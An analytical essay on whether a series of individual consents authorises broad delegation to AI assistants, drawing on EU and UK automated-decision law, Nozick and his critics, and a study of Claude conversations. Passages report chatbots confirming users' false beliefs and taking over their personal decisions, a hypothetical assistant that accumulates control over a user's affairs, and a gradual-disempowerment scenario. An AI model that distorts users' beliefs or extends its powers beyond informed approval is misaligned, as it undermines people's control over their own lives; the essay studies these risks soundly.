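The GDPR's drafters doubted that consent can be free where one side has much more power. Recital 43, in the law's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a public authority. If a city offered to have software decide housing benefit claims, and anyone who declined had to wait three months for an official, a claimant behind on the rent could hardly refuse.

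The city would do better to rely on the second exception and get a law passed. Legislators would then have to authorise the system in public and write safeguards into the law, and voters could remove those legislators from office. An individual claimant would lose the power to say no, but she had little of it anyway. Employees also have little power to refuse their employers, and in some countries works councils can approve or reject a system on behalf of the whole workforce.

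### SCHUFA: a human signs, but the score decides

The ban covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a human sign off on whatever the software produces. The main case on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved. It gave the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) its first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

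SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

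If SCHUFA was right, it didn't owe OQ a proper explanation because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. The CJEU held that the score therefore played a determining role, and that calculating it was already an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies could get around the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another formally decide.

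The judges in SCHUFA also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions, and people can seem to waive a right by never using it. Since that ruling, an organisation can't treat a person's failure to object as permission.

The judgment applies only when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the court gave no figure for that. It surely covers a bank that rejects 95% of applicants with poor scores, but it might not cover one that rejects 60%. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive. The court also didn't ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised them.

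SCHUFA matters for delegation because people can hand over a decision in practice while a human still formally makes it. Ruth approved her insurance policy, but if she would have clicked "approve" on any policy the assistant offered, the assistant effectively chose it. That alone doesn't make her approval invalid, because people are normally free to rely on recommendations in their own affairs, whereas the bank's reliance on the score harmed OQ, who had no say in it. But the company couldn't then use Ruth's click as evidence that a human checked the choice.

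### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining the logic

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

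In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that says the information is a trade secret has to show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

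The judges' main reason was that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. The GDPR also requires organisations, when they collect the data, to give meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of automated decisions. So in principle a person gets one explanation before she agrees and another after the decision.

The first explanation can only be general. A bank can tell an applicant that unpaid bills count against her, but neither of them may know yet that a mistaken entry will lead the bank to refuse her the loan. This is a good reason for her to keep the right to contest the decision after she consents. But that right doesn't always help in practice. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the ruling.

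### One loan application

Marta applies online for a €9,000 loan to replace her car. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, an employee sees it and presses "confirm", and Marta gets a refusal four minutes later.

Article 22 almost certainly applies. Losing the loan affects the applicant significantly. If the bank nearly always refuses people with her score, the agency made an automated decision when it calculated the score. The employee's involvement doesn't change this unless the employee has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

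The bank and the agency therefore need an exception. The bank could argue that the decision was necessary for the contract. It must assess borrowers before lending, but it is less clear that software must do this alone, since the employee could have done it.

The bank could instead rely on Marta's consent. She accepted the terms of its app in 2023, let the bank analyse her spending for a budgeting tool in 2024, and ticked a box to receive personalised loan offers in 2025. The bank could argue that these acceptances show she is happy for software to handle her finances. She may be, but the argument fails because none of the three requests mentioned automated refusals.

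Marta's consent would be much more likely to count if she ticked a separate box on the loan form. The box would have to say that software will decide the application using the agency's score, explain roughly how, and offer a decision by an employee instead. Her tick would then be consent to this kind of decision. If choosing the employee meant a higher interest rate or a month's delay, it would be doubtful whether she had consented freely.

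Suppose she ticked the box and still got the refusal. She asks for an explanation and learns that she would have qualified if not for a €300 phone bill listed as unpaid. She had paid it, so she sends the receipt and asks for a human to reconsider. The bank may still refuse for another reason, such as her income, but it can't simply reply that she agreed to let the software decide.

### Relaxing the rule

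Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. For most personal data, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions. They can rely on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using data, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, where explicit consent is still one of the permitted grounds.

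British law now treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling (using software to evaluate a person, as in credit scoring) produced the decision, according to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the new text. An employee who only presses "confirm" would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

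A British bank therefore doesn't need Marta's consent to reject her automatically. In one respect this is more honest than treating a box she barely noticed ticking as permission, because the bank has to rely openly on the statute. But she can no longer refuse an automated decision in advance, and her protection depends on what happens after she complains.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, the same package as its cookie rules. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*, a law firm's guide, says the proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

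The new wording might change little, since the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The second part looks more important. A human could decide almost any loan application, so if that ruled out the contract exception, banks could hardly ever use it. Under the Commission's version, Marta's bank would have a good argument that it didn't need her consent.

The member states resisted part of this. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the next version kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It also kept the point about contracts, in a recital, which guides how courts read the law. The package is not yet law, so the existing Article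 22 still applies. EU leaders had called for a deal by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

There are good arguments for relaxing the rule. Automated decisions are quick and cheap, and few companies could afford a careful human review of every €10 phone contract. A strict rule may also encourage companies to hire people who approve decisions without checking them. Credit officers may be more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, but a bank that adds a tired reviewer to satisfy the law could easily make its decisions slower without making them fairer. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv calls the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in completely the wrong direction.

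Consumer and digital rights groups disagree. *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the Commission's changes go far beyond simplification and weaken longstanding protections. A loose reading of "necessary" is particularly dangerous. People need bank accounts, phones and insurance, and if every provider prefers software and can call that preference necessary, customers can't avoid automated decisions by shopping around.

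Empty sign-off is also a reason to improve human review. A reviewer who looks only at contested cases, has the applicant's evidence and can overrule the software is more likely to be useful than one who confirms everything. Article 22 and the new British rules both provide for that kind of review, but it helps only people who know that software made the decision, understand it well enough to object and have the time to do so.

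Another part of the Omnibus could make objecting harder. CK's claim to an explanation rested on the GDPR's right of access. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission wants to stop people from abusing that right for purposes other than protecting their data, such as demanding compensation. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Marta mainly wants a loan, so she might have to argue that her request was about protecting her data.

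## Thought experiments on whether acceptable steps make an acceptable whole

Most of the problems so far have come from acceptances that were careless, uninformed or too narrow. Suppose instead that all of Ruth's acceptances were valid, because she understood each request, could have refused it, and got what she agreed to. A defender of accumulated consent would still need premise 3, that individually authorized steps add up to an authorized whole. Some properties carry over from parts to wholes, as when red bricks make a red wall, but others don't, since light bricks can make a heavy wall. Philosophers disagree about whether authorization carries over.

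### Nozick's case that just steps add up

The best-known argument that acceptable steps make an acceptable whole comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. Nozick holds that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". On this view, whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they got it, not on how equal or useful the result is.

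Nozick lets the reader pick any starting distribution of money that seems fair. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to a home game. Over a season, a million fans each happily drop a quarter into his box, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Each fan was entitled to her quarter and chose to spend it this way. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. A government that wanted to preserve the original distribution would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they choose, or keep taking it back.

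This is the strongest support for premise 3. If Ruth rightfully controlled her affairs in January and freely handed over that control piece by piece, a critic seems obliged to say which step wronged her.

### People who sell shares in themselves

Chapter 9 of the book applies the principle to power over people. Some people who want money divide control over their own lives into separate rights, such as deciding where they live, what they wear or which willing suitor they marry, and sell some of these rights as shares in themselves. At first, buyers treat the shares as joke presents. Then others see serious uses for them and want a say in which drugs people take, how much of their income goes to various causes and whether they fight in wars.

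Some sellers find that one person, or a small group, has bought nearly everything they sold. Nozick writes that this domination is "not unjust", because it came about by voluntary exchange from a fair start, but that some people find it "intolerable". New sellers therefore limit how many shares one buyer can hold. Ownership spreads, and people spend their days at shareholders' meetings voting on one another's hairstyles. After three days of trading at a convention, everybody owns one share in everybody, including themselves, and they make all the decisions at a single meeting. Nozick calls this system "demoktesis", ownership of the people by the people, and remarks that it is recognisably a modern democratic state.

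Nozick's preface describes the story as "designed to make such a state quite unattractive", although it could pass for a defence of accumulated consent. *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023), the Fraser Institute's sympathetic guide to his work, takes it to show how the subtle growth of government power inevitably leads to rights violations. The sales are voluntary, so that reading fits only the end of the story, when some young people refuse to join. They may leave for Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months, but hardly anyone wants to let them stay and opt out.

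Nozick also denies that an imagined series of consents can justify a real institution to people who never consented. If the imagined history depends on everyone's consent and some actual person would refuse, he considers the institution unjust, unless some other just history could have produced it. A company therefore can't defend an assistant's powers by describing approvals that a sensible user might have given.

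A defender can get premise 3 from Nozick's principle, but must then accept that a person can end up under someone else's control without injustice. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick says he believes a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Locke, on whose theory Nozick builds, argues in a passage quoted by Simmons (1979) in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that a man can't enslave himself by consent, because he doesn't have that kind of power over his own life to give away. If Locke is right, there are some outcomes that no series of steps can authorize.

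A second story in the same chapter helps show why the challenge to name the bad step is also weaker than it looks. Nozick imagines a slave with a brutal master. The master becomes kinder, then lets his slaves work for wages and send him three-sevenths of them, then hands his power to a vote among 10,000 of the slaves. Eventually they count the last slave's vote too, though it matters only in a tie. Nozick asks which change made this no longer the tale of a slave. He expects readers to have trouble answering and to wonder whether voters in a democracy are free. But a gradual process can change something without any one step making the difference, as when a man goes bald. A critic of accumulated consent can give this answer about Ruth, just as a democrat can give it about the slave.

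### What the fans didn't foresee

G. A. Cohen's *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, the opening chapter of a 1995 book, argues that a fan's willingness to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play doesn't show that she is willing for him to become $250,000 richer than everyone else. She may care more about living among equals than about basketball, and may never have thought about what the payments would add up to. If she would have kept her quarter had she known the result, her payment does much less to justify it.

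However, knowing might not have changed her behaviour. If she kept her quarter, Chamberlain would still have $249,999.75. She could sensibly pay even while wishing that nobody did, because she can barely change the total by herself. To get the result she wants, she needs an agreement with the other fans or a law. Ruth is in a better position because she takes all the steps herself, so she can stop once she sees the total.

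Cohen also objects on behalf of third parties. Nozick thinks the people who stayed at home have no complaint because they still have their own shares. Cohen replies that money brings power, and that one reason to limit how much anyone holds is to stop them from gaining too much power over others. On this view, a person's position can get worse even if she has as much money as before. Children born after the season also grow up in a less equal society without having agreed to the payments that caused it.

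Nozick would reply that other people's choices narrow our options all the time without wronging us. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree about who is most attractive. The most desirable pair marry each other, then the next, until the last man can choose only between the last woman and staying single. Nozick considers the last man's choice voluntary because everyone who limited it acted within their rights. This is convincing about marriage, but less so where the third party comes under someone's power, as Ruth's husband did when software he had never authorized chose his insurer.

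### How fair agreements can undermine later ones

John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Nozick's main target, replied in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978). Even if people start with fair holdings and make only fair deals, he argues, wealth may collect in a few hands over time. Its owners can buy political influence and better schooling for their children, and everyone else then bargains with fewer opportunities and less of a say. The grandparents' agreements have then made their grandchildren's agreements less free and fair, even though nobody cheated.

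Rules about individual contracts can't prevent this, because every contract obeyed them. Rawls therefore wants a second set of rules, such as inheritance taxes and public support for education, to restore fair conditions from one generation to the next. He compares them to the draft in professional basketball, which gives the weakest teams first pick of the new players so that teams are more evenly matched each season, while the games are still played by the ordinary rules.

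This can happen on a small scale in one person's life, when earlier approvals, all of them valid, make later ones less free. In January, Ruth could easily refuse a permission because she was already doing the work herself. By November she had lost track of which bills were due, and refusing meant taking back a job she no longer knew how to do.

Nozick had already argued against special principles for society as a whole. He says we understand small cases much better than complex wholes, which we can hardly take in, so our sense that a whole is unfair is unreliable. If we find a principle sound in case after case and it leads to a surprising overall result, we may have to change our minds about that result. A defender of gradual delegation could say that Ruth's December looks alarming only in summary, and that someone who had watched each month go by would find nothing to object to.

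That is a good answer to someone who merely dislikes the result. But Rawls describes how earlier steps can damage later ones, and we can look for that damage in a small case by asking at each step whether the person could still refuse on decent terms. Nozick himself thinks nobody may acquire all the drinkable water in the world, whether by taking it or by buying it from willing sellers. So even for him, innocent purchases can add up to something forbidden when they leave other people badly enough off.

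Thomas Porter's *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) points out that Rawls's argument can be read as claiming either that Nozick's followers should want the background rules by their own standards of free and fair dealing, or that those standards are too weak, so deals that meet them aren't really free and fair. Porter thinks Rawls meant the second. But someone who thinks the last man's choice of wife was voluntary will disagree about what freedom is, and the argument gives them little reason to change their mind.

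Porter mainly objects that the argument doesn't determine whom the background rules should protect. The rules will apply only within a country if we assume that only fellow citizens owe one another fair conditions, and globally if we assume that everyone does. Porter acknowledges that Rawls never claimed otherwise. But anyone who applies the argument to AI assistants would need a separate reason for deciding whether the rules should protect only users or also their families and the people they write to.

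### The self-torturer

Chamberlain's fans and Rawls's traders affect one another. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) needs only one person.

A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can leave the dial where it is or move it up one notch, and he gets $10,000 for each notch. He can never turn it back. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, though he can between settings that are far apart. Each week he may try out other settings before he decides, so he knows how the higher settings feel. If he moves up every week, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give it all back to switch the device off.

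Every step looks rational. At setting 300, for example, he can stay put, or he can move up to 301, feel just the same and have another $10,000. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such circular preferences. They hold that someone who prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A.

One response is that some of the notches must be bad deals even though he can't feel the difference each one makes. He would pay at least $10 million to escape the total pain, an average of at least $10,000 per notch. The money also matters less to him as he gets richer, so the early notches may be worth taking and the later ones not. But White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, follows Quinn in thinking that this misses the puzzle. Suppose the man had a single choice between living at setting 700 and living at 701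 with an extra $10,000. Taking the money seems reasonable, and a difference he will never feel hardly seems like a loss.

Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he plans to stop at 300, he will be tempted to go on to 301 when he gets there. But he foresaw that temptation when he made the plan and has learned nothing new since, so Quinn thinks the plan still binds him. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that the man can expect to regret abandoning the plan, because he would have no better reason to stop later.

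This is sound practical advice, but White objects that it doesn't explain what goes wrong for a man who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before it gets too bad, keeps taking the money and ends up in agony. He has clearly been irrational, even though he had no plan to break.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the man's mistake lies in his whole pattern of choices. He wants a reasonably comfortable life, which is a vague goal, like writing a good book. No particular hour at the desk is essential to the book, but someone who skips every hour won't write it. Similarly, no particular notch ruins his comfort, so no single choice to advance is irrational, but never stopping is. For the same reason, he is allowed to stop and turn down $10,000. This account explains the irrationality well but is less useful as guidance, since he can tell himself every week that this isn't the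 notch that matters.

White proposes that he should be guided by the plan that would have been reasonable at the start, even if he never made one. Ruth could ask what limits she would have set in January if she had foreseen the whole year. An assistant might reasonably treat such an imagined plan as a reason to pause and ask her, but not as permission to continue, because she never gave it.

Quinn's puzzle is about rationality, and it doesn't refute premise 3. The man knows the terms, can sample the results and may stop in any week. A follower of Nozick can say that he authorized his own misery, since people are entitled to make terrible choices. But the puzzle does undermine the use of his choices as evidence of what he thinks of the outcome. He willingly took a thousand steps to setting 1,000, but he would pay $10 million not to be there. Ruth's willingness to take each step is similarly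 poor evidence of what she thinks of the total.

Most of the harm comes from his being unable to turn the dial back. If he could, he would return to a bearable setting as soon as he noticed the pain. As it is, his best protection is the weekly trial, provided he uses it to compare his current setting with 0, because he will never learn anything by comparing it with last week's.

### When carrying on counts as agreement

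A defender may say that Ruth did accept the total, because she kept using the assistant. Locke made a similar argument about governments. Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey the state, so he held that people consent tacitly by enjoying what it provides. He thought owning land or travelling on the highway was enough.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is really free to leave his country. He says we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Hume adds that people who believe they owe allegiance by birth don't think they have a choice, so it is absurd to infer from their behaviour that they made one. The same applies to some of the visitors who accepted cookies because they thought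 they couldn't use the site otherwise.

Hume objected that a man carried onto a ship asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and dying. Ruth, however, chose to start delegating to the AI, and in January she could have stopped without difficulty. Stopping in December would mean a weekend of sorting out bills and possibly another search for a doctor, which is inconvenient but manageable. Hume's objection therefore doesn't rule out tacit consent in her case.

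Silence can be real consent. In Simmons's example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and everyone is now obliged to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count:

1. The person knows that someone is asking for her consent.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
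3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely bad consequences for her.

If the chairman had asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, silence would have meant nothing.

The users whom Anthropic moved to auto mode in August could object easily and without penalty, but Simmons's awareness condition is harder to meet. T. R. Edward varies the boardroom example by imagining a member who has stopped listening. His silence sounds like everyone else's to the chairman, but it isn't consent by Simmons's conditions, and neither is the silence of a user who closed the notice without reading it. Users could also switch back whenever they liked. That was good for them, but without a deadline for objecting, their silence at any given moment did little to establish consent.

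Ruth's continued use fails as consent at an earlier point. Nobody described the total to her and asked if she objected, so her silence isn't an answer to anything. She may well be pleased with the assistant, but Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude from consent as an act, and only the act creates rights and obligations. He also distinguishes consenting from doing something that merely suggests one would consent. If Ruth tells her friends they would be idiots not to let an assistant run their lives, she would presumably say yes if asked, but nobody has asked her.

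A formal choice might make staying count as consent. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens saying that the city offered such a choice. A young man who had come of age and seen how the city worked could take his property and leave, and by staying he agreed to obey. Simmons doubts that a modern state could do the same, because what people value most is often their home, family and friends, which they can't take with them. An AI company wouldn't have this problem. It could describe everything an assistant now controls, offer to hand any of it back, and ask whether the user wants to continue.

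### Every link, or one look at the whole

One way to think about how separate consents combine is the chain model, in which the whole is authorized only if every step was valid. Nozick's principle has this form, since it requires a just start and that every step after it be just.

The chain model is hard to satisfy. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of being valid, the chance that all ten are valid is about 35%. For six steps, roughly the number Ruth took, it is 53%. To be 90% sure of all ten, we would need to be about 99% sure of each.

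The 35% figure depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that defects in consent occur independently. Most of a person's clicks come from the same habits, so their ten consents are probably all good or all bad, depending on how careful they are. If the defects always occurred together, the chance that all ten steps were valid would be 90%.

A defect in one approval doesn't always undermine the others. If Ruth removed the cap on bills without thinking, that doesn't affect her permission to draft emails. But the search for a new doctor was only necessary because of the new insurance, so a defect in her approval of the insurance would carry over to the search. Nozick thinks an institution is about as just as we can expect if past injustices played no significant part in producing it and a just history close to the real one could have led to it. An approval that Ruth gave carelessly but would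 have given anyway can probably be treated the same way.

On the endorsement model, one informed decision about the whole can make up for earlier defects. The legal version is ratification, and Simmons allows something similar when he says his conditions no longer matter if the person confirms that her silence meant consent. Suppose that in December the assistant shows Ruth a single page stating that it answers all her mail, pays household bills of any size, chose her insurer and her doctor, and can work out from her email when she is ill. The assistant then asks which of these powers she wants to take back. If she reads the page and lets the assistant keep them all, it hardly matters whether she was paying attention in September.

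The whole is harder to understand than any one step, so Ruth's chance of getting this single decision right might be well under 90%. But with a 90% chance at each of six independent steps, she has only a 53% chance of getting them all right, so the single decision is still better unless her chance falls below that. Even if she got all six steps right, she would still face Solove's problem of what the permissions make possible together.

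The endorsement must also be valid, which depends on when it happens. Asking the self-torturer at setting 1,000 whether he accepts his situation is pointless, because he can't change it. Ruth should get her page while it is still easy to go back. By December she is also used to the arrangement and out of practice at running her own affairs, so her approval may partly reflect dependence. A defender can fairly answer that all adult preferences have a history like this. For example, a man who came to like trains after selling his car ten years ago really does like them.

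Ruth also cannot endorse anything on her husband's behalf, and her answer covers only the powers listed on the page. If the assistant gains three more by March, nobody will have asked her about the full set.

A defender of accumulated consent has a stronger case by appealing to endorsement than to the chain, but must then concede that Ruth's authority for the whole would come from her decision in December and no longer from the earlier clicks. Those clicks would still have helped her make that decision by letting her see the assistant's work first.

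## From individual reliance on AI to a collective loss of influence

Ruth's decision in December could authorize more than her earlier clicks did, if she can judge how well the arrangement suits her. People's ratings of their own chatbot conversations give some reason to doubt that people can always judge this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

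They were looking for conversations with the potential to disempower the user in one of three ways:

1. Reality distortion: the conversation could give her false beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms that her colleagues are spying on her.
2. Value judgment distortion: she leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, as when she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
3. Action distortion: she hands over actions that ought to express her own values, as when she sends a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

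Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript. A doctor has similar potential power over a patient and may never misuse it. To protect privacy, one AI model screened the conversations and another graded them on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

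Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common when the subject was personal, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of use.

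Action distortion comes closest to what Ruth is doing. Some users asked what to text a romantic interest, sent the chatbot's wording unchanged and came back for the next line, for 50 or 100 exchanges. Within one conversation, most users who delegated like this kept returning with the next decision rather than handing over bigger and bigger ones, as Ruth did over a year.

About 0.018% of all conversations contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message and regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

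### Why good ratings are weak evidence of authorization

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area.

Ratings like these are hard to interpret as evidence that users willingly handed over decisions, because the conversation may have shaped the judgment behind the rating. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy will probably think the chatbot was helpful, and ratings did stay above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. A company might still cite the ratings, since people who like the results of delegating presumably meant to delegate, even though a thumbs up isn't permission.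 High approval rates for a coding agent's actions are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that most of the actions are routine.

Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for, but it also suggests that people can recognise a bad delegation once they have seen the results. Their approval therefore carries more weight after they have seen the results than when they hand the decision over.

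The evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that told them to use their own judgment. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues offer another reading, that people may simply want to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority over them, and a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS may have lost nothing she cares about.

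If this reading is right, the high ratings favour the defender of accumulated consent. A man who dreads writing difficult emails and is glad to hand them over has got what he wanted. To distinguish him from someone a chatbot has persuaded to defer, researchers would have to ask both of them again months later, because single conversations can't show the difference. A wish to defer, like any permission, also covers only some decisions. A man who wants help with one message to his girlfriend may not want a chatbot to decide whether he should stay with her.

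The ratings also matter because developers train chatbots partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that scores replies during training, using 360 invented prompts chosen to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. Training on such scores probably wouldn't push a chatbot toward taking over people's decisions, but it wouldn't do much to prevent that either.

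Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. That sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the overall rise took months. Personal subjects became more common, yet the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot. Or Claude may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that people come to rely on AI more the longer they use it.

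### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what could happen if people and organisations everywhere kept handing more over to AI. (Two of them later worked on the study of Claude conversations.) In their scenario, no AI system has to seize power or even want it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
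2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour and thought, so they can't afford to neglect people too badly.
3. Replacing people with AI weakens both of these.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
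5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and political influence can bring in more money.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, and may even struggle to survive.

Every society so far has needed human labour and thought, so the need is easy to overlook. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and he can pay for it because somebody needs his work too. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that an army of machines would remove.

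Some of these claims are better supported than others. There is plenty of historical evidence that governments treat people better when they need them. The argument that AI will end that need requires AI that can do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply than people, because when earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others. The claim about survival is the most speculative, because it assumes that all the other protections fail as well.

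### From one firm's decision to citizens' lost leverage

An accounting firm might let AI prepare its clients' tax returns, find that the returns are good, and stop paying partners to check them. It could then charge half as much. Rivals that still checked every return would lose clients, so they would drop the checks too. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage and possibly go out of business. Students who expected AI to take over accounting would stop training for it, even before AI could do the whole job, leaving firms with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate.

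As the same thing happens in other trades, a smaller share of the country's income comes from wages and a larger share from AI profits. The government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from workers. It has less reason to pay for good schools, because its revenue no longer depends on a skilled workforce, and less reason to fear a strike. People can still vote, but the government loses less by ignoring them, and AI companies have more money for lobbying.

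To support the last part of this chain, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely largely on oil revenue. Their governments don't need to tax people much, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and tend to be less answerable to everyone else. The comparison is suggestive, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which has earned a great deal from oil for decades and remains a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found the oil. Other established democracies might also remain democratic.

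Taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also make people dependent on the state just when the state depends less on them. They are right about the dependence, though it needn't leave people powerless. Pensioners already live partly on state payments and have plenty of political influence because they vote. The argument holds only if voting stops giving people influence once the state doesn't need them for anything else, and no country has yet been in that position.

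### What competition does to consent

Kulveit and colleagues discuss influence but don't ask whether people have consented to losing it. The conclusions about consent in the right-hand column are inferences from their argument.

| What the paper argues | What follows for consent |
|---|---|
| Firms and states that hold back from AI fall behind, and people who avoid it may miss out on parts of culture | Refusing costs more as other people accept, so later acceptances say less about what anyone wants |
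| The loss of influence would be global | It would also affect people who never accepted anything, and users can't consent for them |
| People stop investing in human skills, institutions stop relying on them, and the loss may be permanent | Consent becomes harder to withdraw, even if the "off" button still works |

The accountants show how people can choose freely and still reach a result none of them wants. Suppose a town has two firms. If both keep human checks, each earns $500,000 a year. If both drop them, fees fall and each earns $400,000. If only one drops them, it takes most of the clients and earns $700,000, while the other earns $200,000. Each firm earns more by dropping the checks, whatever the other does, so both drop them and each earns $400,000 instead of $500,000.

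Nobody has threatened the partners, so on the usual definition nobody has coerced them, and their agreement with the AI company may be valid. But it is little evidence that they want an accounting trade without human checks, because they would have signed either way. Like Cohen's basketball fans, they could act on a wish to keep those checks only through an agreement with the others or a law. Their clients do pay less, which is why people usually welcome this kind of competition.

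In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes people as voluntarily granting AI more and more power "in a vicious cycle". People can be caught in such a cycle even when their choices are voluntary, as the partners were.

A defence based on consent is harder to apply to people who never used AI. But the fact that they lose out isn't enough to show that someone has wronged them. When a better café opens across the road, the owner of the old one may go bankrupt, but the new owner didn't need her permission to open. Nozick would presumably say the same about an accountant who loses his job to AI.

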